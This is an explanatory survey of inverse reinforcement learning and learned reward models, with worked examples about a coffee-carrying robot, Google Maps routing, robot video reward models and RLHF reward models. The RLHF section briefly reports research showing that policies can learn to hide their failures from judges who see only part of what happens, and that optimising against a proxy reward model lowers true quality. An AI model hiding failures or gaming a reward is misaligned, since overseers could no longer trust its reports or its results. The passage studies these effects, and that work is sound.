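Suppose the learner knows the household owner minds only spills, but thinks crossing the rug causes one 60% of the time instead of 30%. The owner's choices imply an average penalty of 2.4 for crossing the rug, so the learner infers a spill penalty of 2.4/0.6 = 4, half the true value. As long as the robot plans with the same wrong probability, the two errors cancel and it avoids the rug as it should.

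Then an engineer corrects the probability to 30%. The short route now seems to be worth 9 − 0.3 × 4 = 7.8, compared with 7.29 for the tiles, so the robot starts crossing the rug. The true value of that route is 6.6, so the robot does worse by 0.69 per trip with the more accurate model.

Skalse and Abate proved that, for all three standard behavioural models, any error in the assumed transition probabilities removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right best policies, whether under the true dynamics, the assumed dynamics or any others. A small error in the dynamics doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward either. No bound below 0.5 holds on their 0-to-1 scale, and they found the same for a wrong discount factor. Unlike the failures of transfer described earlier, these failures can happen without any change to the environment.

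As before, the theorem allows any reward on transitions. In the rug example, where only spills carry a penalty, assuming a 29% chance of a spill instead of 30% gives a penalty of 8.28 instead of 8, which is harmless.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner whose own environment differs from the expert's. The learner knows how often the expert visited each state and looks for a policy that visits them equally often. Compared with learning from an expert in its own environment, its loss is at most

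γRₘₐₓd / (1 − γ)²,

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest true reward in absolute value. The distance d comes from adding up the differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities for each state and action, then taking the largest total.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 90 × Rₘₐₓ × d. If the only difference is that the spill probability is 0.30 instead of 0.29, then d = 0.02 and the loss is at most 1.8 × Rₘₐₓ. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, then d = 0.2 and the bound is 18 × Rₘₐₓ. This guarantees almost nothing, because the values of any two policies differ by at most 20 × Rₘₐₓ.

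This bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the bound concerns how well the learner's policy performs, not whether the learned reward is correct. The bound also assumes that the learner can match the expert's visits, which may be impossible if, for example, the expert's robot can climb stairs and the learner's can't.

Viano and colleagues also propose a method that trains the policy against the least favourable dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own. They report that it performed more stably than standard maximum causal entropy IRL when the dynamics differed, in both small and continuous environments. The designer has to choose the distance. If it is too small, it doesn't cover the expert's dynamics, and if it is too large, the learner guards against accidents that can't happen.

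### Goals that a reward cannot express

All these methods assume that some reward on single steps describes what the person wants, but no such reward can describe some ordinary wishes. Suppose the owner accepts a spill on at most one trip in ten and otherwise wants the coffee delivered as fast as possible. Crossing the rug causes a spill 30% of the time, so the robot should cross it on one trip in three.

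No reward makes this policy uniquely best. Its expected total is a weighted average of the two routes' values, one third rug and two thirds tiled, so it can't exceed the value of the better route. With a spill penalty below 5.7, the robot always crosses the rug and spills on 30% of trips. With a higher penalty it never crosses, and at exactly 5.7 all mixtures of the two routes tie.

A learner wouldn't detect the problem, because an owner who follows the rule by crossing the rug on a third of trips behaves just like the noisy owner with a spill penalty of 8. If a new rug causes spills 15% of the time, the owner's rule allows crossing on two trips in three. But the learned reward for the short route is 9 − 0.15 × 8 = 7.8, so the robot crosses on every trip and breaks the rule.

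Adding information to the state solves some of these problems. If the owner minds the second spill of the day much more than the first, the engineer can include the number of spills so far in the state. Adding information doesn't help with a limit on the *chance* of a spill, because even a reward for whole trips gets averaged in the same way. The limit has to be a separate constraint, like those that inverse constrained reinforcement learning is designed to infer.

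Skalse and Abate note that all three standard models assume a fixed discount factor, although behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. For example, someone might prefer a reward of 10 today to 11 tomorrow, but 11 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days. No fixed discount factor fits both preferences, because the first requires a factor below 10/11 and the second requires one above it. The models also leave out people's tendency to give losses more weight than gains.

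### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to rewards that people write by hand. It describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She thinks only of grass and dirt, so her reward includes nothing about lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through lava.

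Instead, they treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, and only in the environments where she expected the robot to work. They assume that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected true reward, in those environments, of a robot that follows the written one. The robot combines this with a prior to work out how likely each possible true reward is. Without lava in the original environments, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer either. The robot then plans pessimistically and avoids the lava.

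Computing this exactly is too hard in practice. One approximation finds how a robot would behave in the original environments if it followed the written reward, then treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations for maximum-entropy IRL. The robot can then use the ambiguity of IRL to identify which parts of the written reward not to trust. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this worked substantially better than following the written reward literally.

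*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method requires the robot to know the original environment, the rewards the engineer could have written and the behaviour each would produce. The robot can therefore misinterpret the choice of an engineer who never thought of a better reward, just as an observer can misinterpret the choice of the shopper who never saw the cheaper peanuts.

The pessimism also makes the robot treat harmless novelties like dangerous ones. Suppose every move carries a penalty of 1. The direct route takes 4 moves, 3 of them over unfamiliar ground, and a detour takes 10. If the robot considers extra penalties of up to 5 for each unfamiliar square, the direct route's total penalty could be 4 + 15 = 19, so it takes the detour. This lowers the total penalty by 9 if the ground is lava with an extra penalty of 5 per square, but raises it by 6 if the ground is harmless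 gravel. Caution lowers the average penalty only if more than 40% of unfamiliar ground is as bad as lava.

More evidence can reduce this drawback. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as evidence about one true reward. It reports that this made the designers' work easier and led to better performance. For the household robot, an engineer could write one reward that keeps it off the rug in the first house and another that sends it over the mat in the second. The second reward is evidence against a penalty of 2.4 for touching any rug or mat. The robot will still avoid gravel unless one of the engineer's environments contains some.

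## How far have learned rewards carried over between robots, roads and other applications?

Learned rewards have carried over well to new destinations on the same roads and, since 2025, to some new robot tasks. They have done worse when the region, the camera or the kind of failure changed, and researchers have usually responded by collecting data from the new setting. Rewards have transferred better than one would expect from the 2020 remark by Ravichandar and colleagues about reward structure, but most of the successes used some local data.

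### Route choice in Google Maps

*Maximum entropy IRL* started with data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same family of methods to the world's road network, with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The researchers learned the reward from about 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. The reward's features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

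This reward transfers to new destinations unchanged. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns from each, the reward has 3,000 numbers in total. A table of the best turns needs up to 3 million entries, because the best turn also depends on the destination. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and run a fast search for each request. Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is more compact than a policy holds here, partly because a turn reliably leads to the next street.

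The study counts a route as correct only if it matches the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route was correct on 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward raised it to 49.6%. The researchers also compared several forms of reward in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham.

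| Form of reward | Numbers in the worldwide version | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | None learned | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | None learned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear in the features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One number per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
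| Neural network plus one number per segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The form of the reward mattered more than the choice between the main probabilistic methods. On car trips, maximum entropy, Bayesian IRL and the study's own method (which includes close relatives of both as special cases) came within one percentage point of each other when they used the same form of reward. Going from a linear reward to the largest one added nearly five points. This supports Ravichandar and colleagues' view that structure strongly affects performance, for which they had cited no study.

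But the part of the reward that helped most, a separate number for each road segment, can't be transferred to other places. On car trips, the best reward beats the hand-set penalties by 3.5 points without these numbers and by 7.6 with them. Some of the largest numbers correct mistakes in the map. The map marked one Nottingham road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed, and the learner offset the error with a large positive adjustment for that segment. That adjustment is useful to drivers in Nottingham but provides no information about roads elsewhere.

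The researchers trained a separate reward for each region of the world. These rewards were less accurate outside their own regions, which the researchers attribute to local preferences. They therefore rejected training a reward in a small area and using it worldwide. This result comes closest to a large-scale answer to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's question about moving a driving reward between cities, although it concerns choosing a route rather than controlling a car.

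Different preferences may not be the whole explanation. "Unpaved" could mean a smooth gravel lane in one region and a track that floods in another, in which case drivers with identical tastes would need different weights. The demonstrations also came from drivers already following navigation directions, so some may have taken a road because the app suggested it. A learner that treats every trip as a free choice would infer that they preferred the road.

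### Treatment decisions in a second hospital

A reward learned from one hospital's records can fail at another because factors missing from the records distort it. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors gave a quarter of patients treatment A because they had low blood pressure. The records omitted this, so the learned reward favored treatment B for everyone.

Suppose the doctors in a second hospital follow the same rule, but 60% of their patients have low blood pressure. The same learner would now infer that A is better, by log 1.5, or about 0.4. The two learned rewards would therefore favor different treatments, even though both groups of doctors would treat any given patient the same way.

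Recording blood pressure in both hospitals would solve this example. In practice, engineers would also have to redefine the states wherever the hospitals measure different things, and re-estimate how patients respond to treatment. Hao and colleagues' method for moving a reward between settings needs patient records from the second setting for this. Their sepsis experiment used a simulator, so it is much weaker evidence for transfer than Google's, which at least compares predictions with what real drivers did.

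### Robot rewards from video and a written instruction

Older robot methods, such as guided cost learning, usually infer a reward from demonstrations of the task the robot will perform. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that most IRL methods therefore need new demonstrations whenever the task changes. Some researchers learned rewards from videos of people instead, but typically built each reward model for one robot setup.

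Since 2025, several groups have trained general-purpose reward models that take a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the orange cup on the red plate", and output a score for how much of the task the robot has completed. Because the score depends on images rather than joint angles or motor commands, the designer does not have to match one robot's actions to another's. But robots still differ in how they move, what they can grasp and how they look on camera, so the same score may not mean the same thing for two different robots.

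*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts with about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, filmed where the robot will work, and adds a large public collection of robot videos. Frame t of a T-frame demonstration gets a progress score of t/T. If the instruction doesn't match the video, every frame scores zero.

Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so the researchers create some by running videos backwards. For example, a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might stop at frame 6 and rewind for three frames. The labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the video looks much like one of a robot dropping the cup.

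The progress score becomes the reward at each step, with a bonus when a person judges that the robot has succeeded. Because success ends the attempt, the bonus must make up for the rewards the robot gives up by finishing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, a robot that stays at a score of 0.9 collects a total discounted reward of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while finishing earns 1 plus the bonus. Finishing is therefore worthwhile only if the bonus is above 8. Zhang, Luo and colleagues considered detecting success automatically from a high score, but found that the range of scores varied too much between new tasks.

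### Accuracy on new tasks and robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model to score a robot's whole attempt at a task from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). They create examples of failure by cutting successful videos short and by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

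Researchers tested 22 models on 2,831 examples with human-checked scores and task descriptions that did not appear in their training data. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points, but its error was 1.39 on one set of videos of a two-armed robot. The error of OpenAI's GPT-5, a general model from 2025, ranged from 0.28 on one set to 1.37 on another. An average error across many robots therefore does not reliably predict the error on any particular robot.

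Without the created failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On videos from one robot platform, for which the training data already included real failures, the error barely changed (0.806 with the created failures and 0.797 without). So failures recorded on one platform were enough for that platform but didn't teach the model to recognise failures elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million videos covering 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Besides predicting progress, the model learns to pick the better of two attempts, so it can learn from failed attempts without anyone having to give each one an exact score.

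Robometer was tested on new recordings from three institutions, made with robots and human hands, including some bodies that were absent from the training data. The main test was whether the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The measure, *Kendall's tau*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if right and wrong orders are equally common. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean ordering 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

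Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the scores rise with time in successful videos and compared versions of the model trained on different information.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of better and worse attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress labels, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

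The first measure hardly changes, while the second doubles. A model can therefore track progress almost perfectly in new successful videos and still be bad at recognising failure. This matters for training because a robot learning a new task fails most of the time.

Robometer's ranking score fell to 0.44 on a separate collection of robot failures and corrections. Further training on that collection, which contains about 11,000 attempts, raised the score to 0.80. The general model that Robometer was built on reached only 0.10 after the same training. Robometer's earlier training therefore carried over, but the model still needed examples from the new collection to rank these failures well.

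*TOPReward* (2026) tries to avoid reward training. Its score is the probability that an existing vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, answers "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. On a real robot arm, using these scores to weight the training examples led to as many as 10 successes in 10 attempts, compared with 7 in 10 for plain imitation. That difference could easily be luck, so the method's ranking score of only 0.13 in Liang and colleagues' tests is probably the better guide to how far it generalises.

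### Robots trained on these rewards

Several groups have used these models to train real robots. All the robots in the table started with a policy already trained on other data, so the reward only had to improve existing behaviour.

| Reward model | Task | Success before | Success after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Average of five tasks with two small arms | 12% | 68% | 10% with an earlier reward model |
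| RoboReward, larger version | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% with human rewards |
| RoboReward, larger version | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with human rewards |
| Robometer | A single-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% with the smaller RoboReward |
| Robometer | A two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% with the smaller RoboReward |

These are large improvements. The ReWiND robot needed about an hour of practice, and Robometer's single-stage task took at most 45 minutes. But only three of the five ReWiND tasks were new. One had a cluttered scene, one needed a new movement and one used an unfamiliar description. The RoboReward and Robometer results come from 20 trials each, so RoboReward's 80% on the drawer is hard to distinguish from the 90% achieved with human rewards. The gap on the toy monkey is larger, which suggests that errors in the reward still reduce performance.

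RoboReward's results have been mixed. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. This ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. The experiments used the smaller version, so their results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier success. Still, other laboratories may need to check a reward model before relying on it, even if it works well in its designers' laboratory.

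The robot arms in the table that learned from RoboReward and Robometer were of types included in those models' training data. Better evidence for transfer between bodies comes from the SO-101, a small arm that isn't in Robometer's training data. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to score a fixed set of good and bad attempts by this arm, then trained a policy on them. Across two tasks, the policy succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as the best alternative. Robometer was therefore useful on an unfamiliar robot, although the policy's training data also included expert demonstrations of the tasks.

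None of these results proves that the reward is right. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a robot's success also depends on how it explores, how its policy works and how people reset the scene. A reward can therefore improve a policy without measuring progress accurately. Even an accurate reward may not help. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that their reward didn't help a robot whose starting policy confidently performed the wrong task, partly because unlearning bad behaviour took too long.

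### Moving the camera

A learned reward can change when the camera moves, even though the person's preferences haven't. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares rewards for the same simulated robot movements filmed from two positions. Changing the camera position altered ReWiND's rewards by 18.5%, compared with 3.2% for the paper's own model, which is designed to separate the task from irrelevant parts of the image.

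Sometimes the camera doesn't show what a reward model needs to judge a task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a robot that opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A camera on the robot's wrist shows only the front of the drawer, while another camera shows every step. Most of the models gave credit when they received the second view but not when they received the first. Withholding credit is sensible when evidence is missing, but a robot trained on the wrist view would get little reward for doing the task correctly.

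Training on local recordings can help. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) adapts a reward model to a laboratory's own cameras and tasks, using 50 to 200 demonstrations of each of three tasks with cups. On videos played backwards, where the predicted reward should fall, the ranking score was 0.32 to 0.53 without this training and 0.85 to 0.89 with it. Training and testing used the same tasks, robot and cameras, so the result supports adapting a reward model but is not evidence for using one unchanged.

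ReWiND depends heavily on demonstrations from the target setting too. In simulation, its agreement with the correct ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18 when the researchers trained it only on public videos. It also gave poor scores to a successful demonstration of two arms scrubbing a dish. The researchers suspect this was because the public videos contained no two-armed robots and the camera couldn't see the sponge properly.

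### Do pretrained models remove the hand-chosen structure?

With large pretrained models, engineers no longer have to list features for every new task, which was one of Ravichandar and colleagues' concerns. Robometer can give useful scores for tasks and robots it wasn't trained on, given only an instruction. The 2020 claim that reward structures can't be applied elsewhere without modification is therefore no longer literally true.

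But much of the structure that researchers used to choose explicitly is now built into the training data. The common practice of labelling progress by elapsed time makes an assumption about the task, just as using a linear reward does. Suppose the household robot spends four seconds of a ten-second demonstration waiting for someone to walk past. The labels rise by 0.4 while it stands still, so the model learns to reward waiting. Zhang, Wu and colleagues list this assumption among the main limitations of current methods, because real tasks have long plateaus and sudden advances.

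The choice of failures is another assumption. In one video from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a robot drops a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, two general-purpose models from 2026, both scored this as progress, and Opus gave it the maximum score. Of the specialised models, only VLAC-Cut ended near zero. In another video, a robot fails three times before getting two flowers to stay in a vase, and VLAC-Cut's score rose through every failure. Two versions of Robo-Dopamine, another specialised model, correctly lowered their scores each time. These are individual examples, but they show that a model can handle one kind of failure well and miss another.

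The written instruction also replaces some of what IRL was meant to discover. "Take the cup to the sink" doesn't mention spills, so whether the model penalises one depends on how its training data treated similar accidents. The instruction doesn't specify that this owner values a delivery at 10 and a spill at −8. Adding "without spilling" still wouldn't specify how long a detour is worth taking to avoid a spill. The original demonstrations contained evidence about this trade-off.

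Language models can also write a reward as a short program, or propose the features for IRL to weight. This saves the engineer time, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that someone or something still has to break the task into parts, choose the features and measure them. Even a program that checks the cup's position perfectly can't account for what is on the floor if no sensor measures it.

Some recent improvements reintroduce task-specific information. *Yuheng* (2026) argues that models given only an instruction and a video can misjudge the milestones of an unfamiliar task, and that time-based labels cause them to score stalled attempts too highly. It adds reference images of the task at known stages of progress. This takes far less work than designing a new reward, but somebody has to provide a suitable example for each new task.

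Moving assumptions into training data is still often worthwhile, because many tasks can share the same work. Liang and colleagues spent about two minutes on each source of videos, watching ten examples to decide when the task had really ended. They also selected camera views and left out one set of wrist-camera videos in which the object was often out of sight. An engineer using the finished model on a new task doesn't have to repeat any of this. But the assumptions become harder to inspect, because noticing which accidents are missing from a million videos is much harder than noticing that "coffee spilled" is missing from a list of features.

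## Do reward models trained on human judgements avoid these limits?

Reward models trained on human judgements avoid one major limit of demonstrations, because people can judge outcomes that a good demonstrator would never produce. But a reward model still depends on who judged, what they could see and which examples they judged, and its accuracy often falls when any of these changes.

The best-known use of reward models trained on human judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model.

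### Learning from comparisons

Most of these reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, or of two trips by a robot, a person prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))).

As in the Boltzmann rule, β sets how strongly value guides choice. Only the difference in reward matters. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual training loss for each pair, with β at 1:

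log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose the household robot's owner watches recordings of two trips across the rug, one in which the coffee spills and one in which it doesn't. Under the true reward, the dry trip is worth 9 and the spill is worth 1, so with β = 0.25 the owner prefers the dry trip 88% of the time. The rival reward, which subtracts 2.4 for touching the rug, gives both trips 6.6, so under it the owner would choose each trip half the time. A few dozen comparisons can therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no number of demonstrations in that house could do.

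This works because the owner compares actual outcomes. Next-state redistribution changes those comparisons, but potential shaping does not if the trips start from the same place. Comparing whole trips can therefore remove the ambiguity that makes rewards fail under new dynamics, but not the ambiguity that causes problems when the discount factor changes. The comparisons also give no information about outcomes missing from the recordings, such as a spill on the tiles.

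For language models, adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any of the comparisons between those answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, point out that Bradley–Terry scores can therefore be compared only within a single prompt. If a poem scores 9 and a proof written for a different prompt scores 7, the poem isn't necessarily better.

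### What the formula assumes about the judges

The formula assumes that all the judges share one scale of value. If 60% of them like short answers and 40% like long ones, the learner infers that short answers are better by log 1.5, or about 0.4. A language model trained on this reward will write short answers for everyone, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

It also assumes that judges are equally careful about everything. Suppose one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's. A judge with β = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, but a judge who skims long proofs with β = 0.25 picks the better of two such proofs only 62% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will estimate the difference between the proofs as 0.5 instead of 2.

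The formula also assumes that judges add up the reward they see. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people more likely judge how good the decisions are, and found that this model predicted real people's choices better. The difference matters for short clips. Suppose one clip shows the robot setting off over the tiles and another shows it driving onto the rug without a spill. Neither clip contains any reward, but the owner knows that the rug is worse by 0.69 on average and, with β = 1, prefers the tiles 67% of the time. A learner built on the assumption that the owner adds up rewards will infer a penalty of 0.69 for touching the rug. If its reward function also includes the spill penalty, it counts the risk twice. In a house with a 20% chance of a spill, the short route over the rug is truly worth 7.4 and the tiles 7.29, but the extra penalty makes the robot take the longer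 route over the tiles.

Judges also have to see the events that determine the reward. Suppose the owner's camera shows only the sink. An owner who knows the odds of a spill will value every trip over the rug at the average, 6.6, whether or not that trip spilled anything. The learner then can't tell the true reward from the rival, so comparisons lose their advantage over demonstrations. An owner who doesn't think about spills will value the same trips at 9 and teach the robot to prefer the rug. Leon Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that when judges see only part of what happens, RLHF can produce policies that hide their failures or waste effort on making good work visible.

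### New subjects, new tastes and new writers

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well reward models transfer between collections of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of pairs that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked correctly after training on each of three collections about helpfulness. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
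|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 falls from 79.3% to 61.0% when tested on Anthropic Helpful. Some of that fall comes from Anthropic Helpful being a harder test, since even a model trained on it gets only 72.6%. The remaining gap of nearly 12 points is the loss from transfer. The average loss across all the pairs of collections, including some about harmlessness, is 5.2 points.

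These collections differ in several ways at once. The preferred answers average 389 tokens (short pieces of text) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. Le and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of subject, style and labelling policy. Some of the loss may also reflect real differences in what the two groups of judges prefer, rather than errors by the reward model.

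Larger changes of subject can reduce accuracy to close to chance. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), the accuracy of reward models trained on mathematics fell from about 97% on mathematics to between 52% and 56% on other subjects.

Reward models also often fail to pick the answer that suits a particular user's taste. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, produced four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying qualities such as formality and length. They then rewrote the request so that only one answer suited it. For instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, even though the request contained the user's preference. However, language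 models wrote all the requests and answers, so results with real users could differ.

Reward models may also get much of their usual accuracy from detecting obvious faults. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares pieces of creative writing matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models chose the piece that people preferred in 52.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. Models that wrote out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8%, which is good evidence that the problem is partly due to the type of reward model and not only the subject matter.

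A reward model can become less accurate when the writer changes, even if the subject stays the same. *LitBench* (2025) trains reward models on Reddit users' votes for stories. On similar stories, these models beat the best untrained judge, which scored 73%. On newly generated stories, they agreed with people only 60% of the time.

Agnihotri and Kapoor got better results with a judge that outputs the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then used the judge to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, while random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points. The judge's probabilities differed from the true success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, half the error of a judge that used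 the same underlying model in the ordinary way. Its calibration therefore carried over to a model whose answers had not been used to adjust it. It carried over less well to harder problems, where the judge gave an average probability of 28% to answers that were right 17% of the time. These are a company's tests of its own product, and correct answers in maths are much easier to define than good stories.

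### Training against the reward model

Training a language model against a reward model changes the answers that the reward model scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that the scores can become less accurate or easier to exploit as these answers become less like the reward model's training data.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they chose the best of many sampled answers, the large model's score roughly followed

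d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the result.

A benchmark score is therefore useful only if it predicts what happens under this kind of pressure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores on the older RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

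RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original, partly because they must pick one answer out of four instead of two. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. But when the researchers used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, provided that the reward model and the language model came from the same line of models. Results were much worse with a reward model from another line, and some of the highest scorers didn't help at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of reusing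 the model itself, which is close to what Ravichandar and colleagues wrote about reward structures in 2020.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why accuracy predicts so little. In their simplest setting, training changes an answer's *logit*, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward of all answers. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and everything else earns −1. V is then −0.62, and the mediocre answer's logit grows about 18 times as fast as the best one's. Training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this, though a benchmark would count it as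 a mistake. Errors about answers that the language model almost never gives do little harm. The same reward model can therefore be good for training one language model and poor for training another.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy. They used another reward model as the true reward, so the study doesn't measure human satisfaction directly. Other, more specialised tests include *PRMB* (2026) for counselling conversations, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) for individual users' preferences, and *R-Align* (2026) for judges that give reasons. The correlations below use two measures, one based on scores and one on ranks, so small differences between rows mean little.

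| Measure of the reward model | Use | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, in Malik and colleagues | Choosing among 16 answers | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2, in *PRMB* | Choosing counselling replies | 0.63 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Choosing among answers | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| Ranking accuracy, in Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
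| Correct verdicts, in *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| Correct verdicts with sound reasons, in *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 |

Benchmarks predict fairly well which reward models are good at choosing among existing answers, but are much worse at predicting which will be good for training. The last two rows suggest that many correct verdicts are reached for the wrong reasons, as with the robot rewards that predicted over 90% of comparisons correctly but still taught the wrong behaviour. The 0.95 comes from one set of comparisons, and it would be good for other groups to reproduce it.

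### Combining several kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback have different gaps, so a learner might do better by combining them. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. It treats them all as evidence about one hidden reward, but uses a different formula for each. Demonstrations follow the Boltzmann rule and comparisons follow Bradley–Terry. A rating depends on which of several thresholds the trip's total reward, plus random noise, falls between. The chance that a supervisor makes an emergency stop at a given step is 1 − exp(−λC), where C is the reward lost through recent bad actions and λ is the supervisor's strictness. With λ = 0.5 and C = 2, the chance is 63%.

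The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward in six simulated tasks. In the table, a score of 0 matches the true reward earned by acting at random, and 100 matches that earned by a policy trained on the true reward. That policy is only nearly optimal, so scores can exceed 100.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
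| Grid with a distant goal | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Combining all four kinds of feedback did best on all three grids, but it also used more data, because each kind had its own quota. With the total fixed at 64 pieces of feedback, the advantage mostly disappeared. On the grid with a trap, comparisons alone scored 74.5 and all four kinds together scored 46.3. When feedback is limited, collecting only the most informative kind for the task may work better.

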